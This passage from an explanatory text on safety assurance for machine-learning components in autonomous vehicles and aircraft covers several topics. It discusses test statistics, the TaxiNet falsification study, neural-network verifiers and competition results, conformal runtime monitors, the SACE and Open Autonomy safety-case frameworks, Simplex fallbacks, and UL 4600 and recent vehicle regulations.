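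Dependence between trials can weaken the evidence far more. Suppose 30 workers each cross in front of the cart 100 times, and the network detects everyone. If the 3,000 crossings are independent, they support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the network either always or never detects a particular worker, perhaps because of clothing, the developer has run only 30 independent trials, which support a miss rate below about 1 in 10 for the next worker.

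Trials can also be independent but unrepresentative. The network described earlier, which misses half of all crouching people and nobody else, will pass any number of trials in which nobody crouches. If one encounter in 50 in the real depot involves a crouching worker, the true miss rate is 1 in 100, ten times the supposed limit. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, make the same objection to test-set accuracy, which is a good guide only if most future data resemble the data already collected. The developer needs a reason to believe that the trials represent the operational design domain, and that reason belongs in the assurance case.

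### Searching for failures with Scenic and VerifAI

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. A developer can instead write a program that describes the possible situations and let software search them for failures. Scenic is a language for writing such programs. A Scenic program might place an aircraft anywhere within 8 metres of a runway's centreline, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm. The VerifAI toolkit picks specific situations from the description, runs each in a simulator and checks whether the system met its requirement.

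VerifAI also measures the margin by which the system passed or failed. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a run in which it strays at most 1.2 metres has a margin of 0.3, and one in which it strays as far as 4 metres has a margin of −2.5. Search algorithms can use these margins to move towards situations where the system does worse, even before they find a failure.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied both tools to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley the network without telling them which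 images it had been trained on, so they did not know where to look for gaps. They later learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the repeated experiments.

The team varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Each test ran for 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator. Because the aircraft could start well off the centreline, it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether.

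Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning. It also veered off near an intersection about 1,450 metres along, where another runway interrupts the markings. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons, despite the good light. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and suspected that it confused the network. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

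The team next retrained the network on images from its Scenic programs, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original training set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random samples from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Samples spread evenly over the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra samples from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

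The specialised version did better at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers trained the generic version further with extra images of the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. After any such fix, the developer has to run all the tests again.

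These percentages describe the mix of situations in the Scenic program, which differs from the mix at an airport. For example, few aircraft begin to taxi 8 metres off the line and 30 degrees off course. The retrained versions also had an advantage because their training images and tests came from closely related programs. Their scores provide no evidence about conditions the program leaves out, such as fog.

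A directed search makes the measured failure rate even less representative of the rate in operation. In about 1,200 runs on the generic version, one search algorithm learned to start the aircraft between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway about 79% of the time, compared with 10% in the original program. This works very well for collecting failures, but the share of failed runs then depends mainly on the algorithm, so a developer needs a separate random sample to claim a failure rate. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

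### What a neural-network verifier decides

Tests cover individual inputs, while a neural-network verifier tries to determine whether every input in a set, usually an infinite one, gives an acceptable output. It can prove that they all do, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Marabou and NNV, two open verifiers that the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists alongside Scenic and VerifAI, represent the two main approaches.

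Suppose a network has one input x, two neurons and one output y. The neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The simplest method works out the range of each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which can't happen.

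Marabou treats the problem as constraint solving. It combines the network's equations with the negation of the property, here y > 1, and looks for values that satisfy them all. Each neuron behaves linearly on either side of zero, so the solver can split the problem into cases. Here, y equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. Neither can exceed 1, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

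With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Marabou therefore keeps tightening the range of each neuron as it searches (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). A neuron needs no split if its input can't change sign within the current range.

NNV computes reachable sets by starting with the set of allowed inputs and working out, layer by layer, which outputs are possible. The property holds if the final set contains no unacceptable output. NNV usually represents these sets as star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre point plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. An exact calculation may have to split the set at each neuron, much like Marabou's case splits. A faster calculation encloses the true set in a larger one. The larger star set can still record how the neurons depend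 on x. In the example, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1, which proves the property without any split. If an enclosing set contains an unacceptable output, the result is inconclusive, because that output may not be reachable.

NNV3 can also treat the network's weights as uncertain, which is useful when developers store a model less precisely to fit a small computer, as in AMLAS Stage 6. Tumlin and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with errors in one layer about as large as 8-bit rounding would cause. NNV3 proved that the answer would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, and was inconclusive for the other 31. For networks too large to analyse this way, NNV3 has a sampling mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an assurance case shouldn't cite results from this mode as proofs.

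### How large a network can be

The best recent measure of neural network verification tools comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NNV came fifth. Marabou, second in 2023, did not enter.

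The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties posed for it. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, even though no pixel could change by more than 1 level out of 255. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200. Nobody refuted these proofs, but the people who set the problems had already removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose incorrect proofs.

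For object detection, the task in York's stop-sign example, the winner proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property required at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence. The network was a cut-down version of YOLO that took images only 52 pixels wide. At that resolution, the distant stop sign considered earlier would be less than half a pixel wide, so a proof for the real detector would take much more work.

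The overall success rate of 94% also reflects how people chose the problems. Organisers capped the computing time, and proposers selected problems they considered suitable for a competition.

Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and 955 from Agate, whose developer reported a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its results. Marabou can produce proof certificates for a separate checker to examine, but only with some of its features. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such certificates. Until then, a safety case that relies on a proof should include an argument that the verifier is trustworthy.

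### From one answer to a moving vehicle

A proof about a single output doesn't establish that a vehicle stays safe. A network that misjudges the centreline by half a metre in one frame may do no harm, but a much smaller error that always points left can gradually steer an aircraft off the runway. Closed-loop verification accounts for how each command moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input. The tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, computes every command the network might give, applies the equations of motion to find where the vehicle could be a moment later, and repeats. If each step encloses the exact set in a larger one, the excess accumulates, and after enough steps the set may be too large to prove anything.

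One way round this is to find a set of safe states that the vehicle can never leave once inside. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, and three tools settled them all. The networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, compared with millions in an image classifier, and between two and six state variables. In a similar benchmark on the stability of a small quadrotor, two tools settled all 80 problems, but the benchmark also used a neural network to model the quadrotor's physics. Such a proof still needs evidence that the real aircraft moves as the model predicts.

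A camera makes the task harder, since nobody has an exact formula for the picture it will take from a given position. Another benchmark, for an aircraft taxiing controller, uses a second network to generate the pictures. This generator network's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The 60 problems were to determine whether the controller stayed close to a simpler linear model, and nine tools settled all of them. Those proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges. If the generator never includes the aircraft's shadow, the proofs don't cover the clear afternoons on which TaxiNet failed.

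### Why pixel changes are a poor model of fog

Most proofs about image networks concern small, independent changes to pixels. The developer checks whether the network's answer for one picture can change when every brightness value may move up or down by up to a fixed amount. In one set of competition networks trained to resist such changes, the best small classifier was correct and provably stable on 66% of its test images for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, the best figure was 35%.

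Fog changes pixels much more. In a common simple model, each pixel becomes a mix of its original colour and the fog's. Suppose a worker's jacket has a brightness of 40, the fog has a brightness of 200, and half the light from the jacket reaches the camera. The jacket appears at 120, a change of 80 levels, so a proof for changes of up to 8 levels doesn't cover that picture.

Allowing every pixel to change by 80 levels doesn't solve the problem. If the wall behind the worker is less than 160 levels brighter than the jacket, the allowed set includes pictures in which wall and jacket look identical. No detector could find the worker in those, so the property would be false or meaningless. Real fog affects the whole scene according to distance, while the pixel-by-pixel description lets each pixel change independently.

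A better approach is to treat the density of the fog as the uncertain quantity. The verifier then analyses the fog model and the network together. The competition has similar problems for other changes. Six tools settled all 72 problems about handwritten digits slanted by a generative network. For indoor robots, three tools settled 99 of 100 problems about camera movement, but the movements were typically 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. For fog, the developer would also need measurements to show that the mathematical model resembles what the camera sees in real fog.

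Such proofs are also local, meaning that each covers only variations on one picture. To make a claim about the whole depot from 500 such pictures, the developer again has to assume that the pictures are a representative sample.

### Deriving a conformal alarm

No test set or proof covers everything, so many designs add a runtime monitor. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have built several to detect conditions that differ from those in training.

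A common type of runtime monitor uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input with examples held back from training. The monitor scores how unusual each input is. For pictures, the score can be the error of a network trained to compress and rebuild them, since it usually rebuilds unfamiliar pictures less accurately. The developer records the scores of n held-back calibration pictures.

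Now a new picture arrives. If conditions are unchanged, it is exchangeable with the calibration pictures, which means that shuffling all n + 1 pictures would make no difference to their joint probabilities. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, from the highest to the lowest. Without ties, the chance that it is among the k highest is k/(n + 1). This leads to the conformal p-value:

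p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new picture itself. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less, then on average at most 5% of normal pictures will cause a false alarm, whatever the network or scoring method.

Suppose nine calibration pictures have scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. A new picture with a score of 8 has one calibration score above it, so p is (1 + 1)/10, or 0.2. A score of 12 gives (0 + 1)/10, or 0.1. That is the smallest p that nine pictures can give, and an alarm threshold of 1% needs at least 99 pictures. The 5% limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration pictures, about one set in ten would produce an actual rate above 8%.

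Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the standard formula without its two added 1s. A picture stranger than every calibration picture then gets a p-value of exactly zero, which the added 1s would prevent. He combines several p-values into a martingale, which grows when many of them are small and becomes infinite if one is zero. With 5,841 calibration pictures, about one normal picture in 5,842 would have this effect, or about one every five minutes at 20 frames a second.

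### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails easily in a moving vehicle because consecutive frames are nearly identical and so aren't independent evidence. In the martingale, one p-value of 0.01 gives a value of about 4.5, while ten give about 180 million. If the ten come from consecutive frames of the same oddly lit but harmless shelf, the higher value is based on little more than one observation. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the frames are correlated. For one version of the monitor, he uses a short sliding window and assumes that consecutive frames within it differ mainly through random noise. Developers can set the alarm threshold from recorded drives, but they then have only a measured false-alarm rate, without a mathematical guarantee.

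A change in conditions also breaks the assumption, which is what makes the monitor useful. When fog fills the depot, the scores should rise and the p-values fall, but the theory guarantees no minimum rate for this. The score could even fall, because fog removes fine detail and a smooth grey picture may be easy to rebuild. A newly painted floor, on the other hand, might cause constant alarms although the network still detects everyone. The monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is related to whether the network is wrong but isn't the same thing. It may raise no alarm when the network misses a crouching worker in good light.

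Detection therefore has to be measured. Koutsoukos describes a test on Boeing's airport images in which the monitor's training and calibration images contained aircraft and ground vehicles but no people. The test set had 3,249 images of the familiar kinds and 1,135 images of people, which the monitor was supposed to flag as unknown. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen image of a person was scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar image about 85% of the time.

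An assurance case needs the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold the vehicle will use, and the area under the ROC curve alone doesn't determine them. For example, if both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.85 would correspond to detecting about 43% of the people with a 5% false-alarm rate. On this test set, that would mean about 490 people detected, 650 missed and 160 false alarms. Detecting 80% of the people would mean false alarms on about 27% of familiar pictures.

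Neither setting would be acceptable if the monitor were the cart's only protection against hitting someone. Even a 5% false alarm rate averages one false alarm every second for a camera running at 20 frames a second. A monitor that combines frames can reduce false alarms but takes longer to react. The depot cart detects a person at 6 metres and needs 4 metres to stop, which leaves 2 metres to spare. At 3 metres per second, a half-second delay uses 1.5 of those 2 metres.

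## Building the argument for the whole autonomous system

Even if the depot cart's network never misses a person who is visible at 6 metres, the cart can still hurt people. When it brakes correctly for a worker, the forklift behind may run into it. It may knock over a ladder with someone at the top, because nobody wrote a requirement about ladders. A supervisor who takes over by remote control may not realise that the cart has just started to reverse. If the cart rolls through the open loading door onto wet ground, it may need far more than 4 metres to stop. None of these accidents involves a fault in the network, so an AMLAS argument about the network wouldn't reveal them.

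The human operator of a conventional machine deals with many such surprises. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* points out that developers of autonomous systems can't count on this. They have to understand the hazardous scenarios before operation begins and define the conditions of safe use more precisely.

### How SACE divides the problem

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is York's companion to AMLAS for the whole system. York first issued SACE in 2022, and the current version mainly revises the verification stage. Like AMLAS, SACE pairs engineering work with GSN patterns. It leaves the design of individual components to other methods and excludes safety management during operation, groups of cooperating robots, and questions of law and ethics.

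The top claim, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. G1 covers operation inside the defined context, and G7 covers operation outside it. To support G1, the team shows that it has identified the hazardous scenarios, that a set of rules called the safe operating concept would mitigate them, and that the design follows those rules. The team argues this last point one level at a time, from the vehicle down to its components. At each level, the design must meet every safety requirement, and the team must deal with any new dangers the design creates.

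For the depot cart, the eight stages might look like this:

| Stage | Work | Depot cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | Carries parts indoors among adults on foot |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse each decision the system can make | Continues at full speed with a person ahead |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set requirements for the system's visible behaviour | Never strikes a person; slows to walking pace if a sensor fails |
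| 4. Safety requirements | Divide these among subsystems and components | Network reports people at 6 metres; brakes stop the cart within 4 |
| 5. Design | Justify redundancy, fault tolerance and monitoring | Laser scanner added beside the camera |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design introduces | Hard braking throws the load off |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Recognise the boundary and limit the risk beyond it | Cart stops if it rolls into the yard |
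| 8. Verification | Test or prove the requirements at each level | Trial crossings with the complete cart |

The component argument joins the system argument at Stage 4, when the team gives a safety requirement to a learned component. AMLAS takes that requirement as an input, and the top claim of the AMLAS argument supports the SACE claim that the design meets the requirement. SACE in turn supports the assumption in AMLAS that other engineers have derived the system's safety requirements properly. If tests show that a fully loaded cart needs 7 metres to stop, the network must report people from further away, and the team has to repeat its AMLAS verification.

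In Stage 2, the team compares the real situation with what the system believes and lists the options open to the system. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that has an object in its path and can continue, slow down, change course or stop. Continuing at full speed is hazardous whether the robot missed the object or detected it and chose badly. A better detector prevents only the first mistake. False detections can also be hazardous, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

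The argument is weakest on completeness, because G1 depends on a claim about all hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. They recommend expert reviews, simulation and comparison with field data, which can reduce the number of missing scenarios but can't show that none remain. It is also hard to choose how detailed the scenarios should be. An office robot's developers may list "walls" and forget that its laser sensor can't detect translucent ones, but listing every material and every kind of lighting produces too many combinations to analyse.

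SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Britain's Law Commission asked the public whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three won a majority, so a team can complete all eight stages and still face disagreement about whether the result is safe enough.

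### Leaving the operating context

A vehicle can leave its operating context without warning, for instance when a road floods, and may fail to detect that it has. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, so it must determine when sleet becomes snow. Its developers need a boundary that the sensors can measure, with some margin. In another example, a drone allowed to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit.

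Beyond the boundary, the system needs a strategy for keeping risk as low as possible. It may return to permitted conditions, enter a safe mode or hand over to a person. Handover is the least dependable option in an emergency. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car, which travels 1.1 kilometres in that time at 70 miles per hour. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom use. An operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may override a safe action.

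One entry in the guidance's table of transitions is missing a condition. For a vehicle that leaves autonomous mode inside its domain, the table makes safety conditional on a successful and timely handover. For a vehicle that leaves autonomous mode when it is already outside its domain, the entry is only "should be safe". That is true only if somebody else has control or the vehicle has come to rest, so a team using the table should add that condition.

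The guidance illustrates its patterns with short examples, and Hawkins and colleagues say planned case studies will provide fuller ones. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) builds on SACE to create SACRED, a method for railway systems still at the concept stage. This shows that engineers in another industry find the approach useful, but it doesn't test whether teams using SACE miss fewer hazards.

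### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, offer a template for self-driving vehicles that covers the company as well as the machine. They work at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh firm, and designed the framework to help developers comply with UL 4600, a safety-case standard for autonomous products. The top claim is that the "autonomous driver", meaning the system that drives the vehicle, is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Three groups of claims support it:

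- **Live It Right:** the organisations that build and operate the vehicle have sound safety management and a strong safety culture.
- **Engineer It Right:** the developers identified the hazards, designed the system to control them, and tested it rigorously.
- **Operate It Right:** operating restrictions are in place, and the company detects and corrects hazards that appear on the road.

The framework takes this form because a developer can't collect enough crash data before release to show directly that the vehicle is safer than a human driver. Wagner and Carlan would base the decision on testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback after release, a combination they call positive trust balance. They also reject setting low initial safety targets on the promise of later updates. The claims about culture give a reviewer reason to trust the evidence, but they can't make up for missing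 evidence about the vehicle, because a conscientious company can still build a dangerous one.

Engineer It Right relies heavily on quantitative fault trees, which show how combinations of causes lead to a hazard and how often each cause should occur. Operate It Right then requires evidence that the causes occur at those rates in practice. Operating restrictions might include using only routes that avoid schools and cycle lanes.

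A team has to supply its own criteria for acceptable risk, deployment plans, technology and the rules it must satisfy, then fill in the hazards, fault trees, monitoring thresholds and evidence. The published template has nine levels but mostly concerns processes, so the team also needs more detailed arguments about the technology. Wagner and Carlan suggest AMLAS patterns for the learned components. They don't intend to publish the firm's templates for the supporting documents, and the framework doesn't yet cover cybersecurity. The team must also connect its case to the safety case for the rest of the vehicle by stating each case's assumptions about the other.

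Wagner and Carlan report no completed safety case built with the template, and list applying it as future work. They compare it with other published frameworks, including Aurora's and Waymo's, and find that the main claims correspond. This agreement is weak support for the template, partly because Aurora's framework came from Uber's self-driving unit, which had published it after Edge Case Research reviewed it.

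### A verified fallback

Many developers reduce their dependence on a learned component by adding a simpler controller that can take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch gives control to a simple, verified fallback when the state nears a limit. In principle, the sophisticated controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

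Suppose a learned controller chooses the cart's speed and path, and the fallback only brakes. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the cart by 1.8 metres per second every second. From speed v, with delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 3 metres per second, this gives 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 metres. If a person is standing still ahead, the cart is in a recoverable state while it is more than 4 metres from them. A monitor that checks ten times a second must switch at 4.3 metres, because the cart can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check.

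The safety argument has three premises:

1. The monitor notices in time, so the switch acts before the cart can leave the set of recoverable states.
2. The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.
3. Nothing that makes the learned controller fail also defeats the monitor or the fallback.

If the cart starts in a recoverable state and the switch works, the first two premises guarantee safety without the third. At every check, either the cart will still be recoverable at the next one or the fallback takes over in time. But developers usually establish the first two premises by assuming that the monitor and fallback receive correct measurements. They need the third to justify that assumption when the learned controller is failing.

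The second premise is hard to satisfy. If a worker walks towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second, she covers 3.25 metres while it stops, so the fallback needs 7.25 metres. Even if the fallback takes over at 6 metres, the cart is still moving at about 1 metre per second when they collide. The developer has to lower the speed limit, detect people earlier or justify an assumption that workers will step aside. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep flying safely, which is much harder to verify.

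### When glare blinds both controllers

Now suppose low sun through the loading door washes out the camera image, and a worker standing 5 metres ahead disappears from it. The learned controller continues at full speed.

If the monitor measures distance with the same camera, the aisle appears empty and the switch never acts. The first premise is then false, even if the monitor's code and the proof of the switching rule are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say that a monitor should be independent of the components it checks but may take the same inputs. A monitor that shares inputs can catch a bad decision by the learned controller, but not this failure.

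Whether the second premise holds depends on the fallback. Braking doesn't require a camera, so the cart can still stop if something other than the camera triggers the switch at least 4 metres from the worker. But a fallback that steers around people needs accurate estimates of their positions, and a proof of its safety will normally assume it has them. TaxiNet's conventional controller worked correctly but steered the aircraft off the runway because the network's estimates were wrong, so formally verifying the controller would not have helped.

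The third premise is false, and the effect on a fault tree can be large. Suppose the learned controller fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback together also fail in 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in 1 encounter in a million. If just 1% of the learned controller's failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the combined rate is about 1 in 91,000, or eleven times the rate under independence.

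A laser scanner would help against glare, but thick dust or a power cut can disable both sensors. The developer could also make the cart brake whenever the image is unusable. An overexposed picture is easy to recognise, but it is harder to catch what Hawkins and colleagues call "erroneous but credible" information, such as a sharp picture in which a grey jacket blends into a grey wall. In the safety case, the developer therefore has to argue independence separately for each cause. For glare, dust, camouflage and power loss, the developer should show which sensor would still detect the person, or which action would be safe if neither did.

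### One model from camera to controls

SACE lets a team assign separate requirements to perception, decision-making and planning. SimLingo combines these in one model, so there is no separate pedestrian detector for a team to apply AMLAS to. Combining them also makes it harder to tell whether a bad action came from an error in perception or in decision-making. The model can generate text describing the traffic and its plans, but the safety case would need evidence that these descriptions match what caused its actions.

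Yu and colleagues therefore organise their two patterns by instruction and driving situation. Conventional hazard analysis covers only dangerous instructions, so they extend it with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the vehicle follows a safe instruction. Without the pattern for accepting safe instructions, a vehicle that refused every instruction could satisfy the argument.

However, they justify accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the simulator. A better reason on a real road is that ignoring a passenger who shouts "stop" may injure someone. Their nine driving situations are also broad. "Overtake", for example, may be safe on an empty road but fatal with a lorry approaching, so evidence for a claim about overtaking has to cover many traffic conditions.

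Their procedure for building the case also searches the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims and attaches what it finds, but it has no step for a claim without evidence. A team should mark such a claim as unsupported. Yu and colleagues evaluated the patterns by building a safety case for SimLingo themselves, which shows that the patterns can be filled in for one system. They didn't compare the result with another method or ask independent reviewers to assess it. They plan further case studies on other driving models.

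### Templates for AI systems in general

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for a much wider range of AI systems, with an emphasis on generative models. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence found in a review of 112 studies. Its four patterns cover systems whose abilities emerge during testing, comparisons with no correct answer available, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on risk thresholds.

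One review found that many assurance cases argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. At most 10% of the reviewed studies connected claims to monitoring and governance during operation. The accompanying templates require a team to state its comparison or threshold, its standards for evidence, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

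Two of their claim types are particularly relevant to vehicles. One is that the system is safe within tested limits and moves to a safe state when it leaves them. A Simplex design can support this claim if its three premises hold. The other is that the system lacks the ability to do some kind of harm, for example because it can't send commands to machinery. SimLingo is designed to control a vehicle, so its developers could make this second claim only if a separate controller could block dangerous commands.

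Some of the problems that Lee and colleagues describe are less serious for vehicles. They warn that a supplier may update a language model outside the system owner's control, but a carmaker can install a fixed copy and test each replacement before release. They illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. This example gives little evidence of whether the templates would help with a vehicle, where a wrong output can injure someone before anyone has time to review it.

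## What standards and regulators require

Regulators can approve an autonomous system by judging the argument in the developer's safety case, or by setting a fixed list of objectives and process steps and checking each one. Road-vehicle regulators have moved towards safety cases, while aviation authorities are adapting their lists of objectives to machine learning.

The rules for handing control back to a driver illustrate the difference. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car stops itself. A newer draft UN regulation on automated driving set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their choice in the safety case, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British call for evidence. Ten seconds is easy to check and the same for everyone, but it may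 be too short. The SACE guidance cites evidence that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. A manufacturer that has to justify its own figure should have to address that evidence, but it might also persuade an assessor that six seconds is enough.

### UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards and testing organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as the car industry's first dedicated standard for fully autonomous vehicles. The 281-page standard covers the quality of the safety argument and doesn't prescribe a technology or a set of tests. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, the firm behind the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework.

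UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a claim-based safety case and supplies long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer should consider. Most of the prompts are written for light road vehicles. If one concerned snow, the depot cart's developer could answer that the cart never leaves the building, but would then have to support that claim, which the loading door makes harder. Prompts help with the weakest part of a whole-system argument, the claim that the team has found all the hazards, but they can't help with a hazard that the standards committee also missed.

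The second edition of UL 4600, in March 2022, revised the requirements for the safety case and its assessment, and changed the term "self-audit" to "self-assessment", according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The third edition added self-driving lorries in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It doesn't set an acceptable accident rate, so two companies could both follow it and defend quite different levels of risk.

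### Safety cases in vehicle law

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country has to implement through its own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes both in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautions that they don't definitively validate the technology.

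UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also submit a safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks are in the session reports reproduced with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

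The UN Regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of the text to the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations. The Regulation will take effect unless more than one-fifth of those parties object within six months, so the earliest date is around the end of January 2027.

**Great Britain** passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. A self-driving car will need type approval and then authorisation. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, which the government intends to link closely to the UN rules, so the safety case is part of this step. Authorisation depends on whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. In early 2026 the government was still asking what evidence applicants for authorisation should provide. It plans secondary legislation by the second half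 of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department rejects a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one.

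The department cites a study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the United States without a human driver. Even if nobody had died, that distance would rule out only a death rate above about 1 per 19 million miles, at 95% confidence. British roads have roughly one death per 200 million vehicle miles, so a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its fleet did better. Injuries are more common, and Waymo reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, but the department treats this as a comparison with an average driver, not a careful one.

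The department would judge behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner. The department assumes that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is doubtful for learned components. A driving test works for people because someone who stops for a standing pedestrian will almost certainly stop for a crouching one. A neural network may not, so good behaviour on a test route is weaker evidence about a car than about a person.

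**The European Union** has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They set performance requirements and tests, and also require documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. In effect, the manufacturer must argue that the vehicle is safe, but it can't simply choose easy traffic scenarios because the law fixes parameters for them.

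### Aviation's lists of objectives

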